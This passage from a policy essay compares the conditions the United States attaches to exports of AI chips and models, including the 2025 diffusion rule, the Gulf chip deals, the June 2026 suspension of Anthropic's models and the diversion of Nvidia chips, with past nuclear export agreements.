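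*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between control, promotion and leverage. Even data centre companies that earned trusted status could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country in the middle group. India and Israel complained about being left out of the favoured group, and American companies wanted to sell more. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

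That same week, President Trump announced large AI deals in the Gulf. The Emirati deal reportedly involved up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, mostly for data centres run by American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The table compares the terms of these deals with the diffusion rule and two later programs.

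| Arrangement | What the buyer gets | What the United States asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (middle group) | The equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country for 2025–27, or double with a government agreement | Strict security and reporting at larger data centres, and American technology standards in return for the higher limit |
| Gulf chip deals, from May 2025 | Large supplies of leading chips | Investment in the United States, protection against diversion, security and reporting by the companies |
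| AI exports program, ordered July 2025 | Packages of American chips, models and applications, sometimes with government financing | Compliance with American export controls, and a choice of American suppliers |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | A part in joint projects to secure the AI supply chain | A general commitment to protect sensitive technology and rely less on rival powers |

These terms mostly concern who else might get the technology, especially China. A 123 agreement also restricts what the buyer itself may do. None of the four arrangements publicly requires a buyer to test models for dangerous capabilities, which is the first requirement in O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal.

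In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want officials to use the program as a tool of foreign policy and keep it from becoming a way to approve deals companies would pursue anyway. A supplier that offers public support for such deals gives up a chance to ask for something in return.

Fifteen countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration by June 2026. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), former State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk argues that countries that build on American chips, cloud services and models will find switching expensive for decades. If he is right, American officials could offer easy terms now and ask for more later. But a customer that expects stricter terms later has a reason to keep a second supplier, and much software can run on more than one company's model.

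### The orders of June 2026

Soon after promoting exports, the government found a reason to stop one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

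Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set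 out in law.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day but, at the government's request, only to a few partners. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with new safeguards that government researchers had tested, according to Free Press Journal. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

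Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organisation, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this is a licensing system in practice. No single step amounted to licensing, he argues, but together they did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner adds that the administration had not published its framework for testing models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

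The description fits that summer, when two leading developers needed official approval to sell their best models widely. But an ordinary licence has published criteria, and a company that loses one can usually appeal. Conner worries that a president could use secret criteria to favour friends or punish critics. Foreign customers lost access to the models without having broken any condition, so they could do nothing to regain it.

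The order went ahead despite commercial pressure, but that pressure gave officials a reason to end it quickly. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 30 June that such limits could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that by late September the vice president was again praising cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation.

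### Chips that reach buyers nobody approved

Conditions also weaken when the seller does not know who ends up with the product. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happens further down the supply chain (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which sell systems to data centres and cloud companies, which rent them out. Huang said of the final users, "They're not my customers."

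Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Even if every seller in the chain obeys the law, a restricted company can rent computing power through an intermediary without importing a chip. Reactor exporters rarely have this problem, because a power station stays where they built it.

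Nvidia has developed software to help verify where its chips are, but Huang noted that some customers or countries might not accept it. If only one company insisted on such software, it could lose those sales to a competitor. If the U.S. government required something similar for all advanced American chips, buyers would have few alternatives, at least until Chinese chips were good enough for them.

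### State industries and private companies

Governments created the nuclear industry. Until 1964 American companies could not own the enriched uranium in their reactors, and for years afterwards the government ran all the American enrichment plants. Officials could put conditions on fuel because the government was the seller. AI development, by contrast, is led by private companies, which need sales to help pay for the next model and its data centres. The government can restrict what they sell, but it has to rely on them for much of what it knows about the models' abilities.

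Most of the companies that competed with the Americans for the Saudi reactors belong wholly or largely to governments, and a government can accept a loss on a reactor to gain an ally, so state-owned suppliers are not necessarily stricter than private ones. Private AI companies have also imposed conditions that no law required, such as Anthropic's vetting of customers for Mythos. But these companies need revenue, and they will find such conditions harder to keep if they lose customers to less careful rivals.

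Nuclear suppliers had more bargaining power than countries that depended on them for both fuel and protection, such as Taiwan. Since the 1970s, buyers with money, strategic importance and a choice of suppliers have usually won better terms. India got an exception without giving up its weapons, and Saudi Arabia kept open the possibility of enrichment after refusing for years to rule it out. Weak demand for reactors helped such buyers. PBS reported that the Trump administration was aiming for 20 nuclear business deals around the world. A government in a hurry to sign agreements will find it hard to insist on strict terms.

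In AI, suppliers had more bargaining power than buyers in late 2026, at least for leading chips and the best models. Demand for Nvidia's chips was still growing fast, and foreign customers had no way to resist the June order. The Gulf states could bargain better than most because they had money and electricity to offer. Customers who needed only a good model could download a Chinese one without accepting any conditions. So far, American officials have used their bargaining power mainly to attract investment and keep chips away from China. They have asked for far fewer commitments about how the buyers themselves will use AI.
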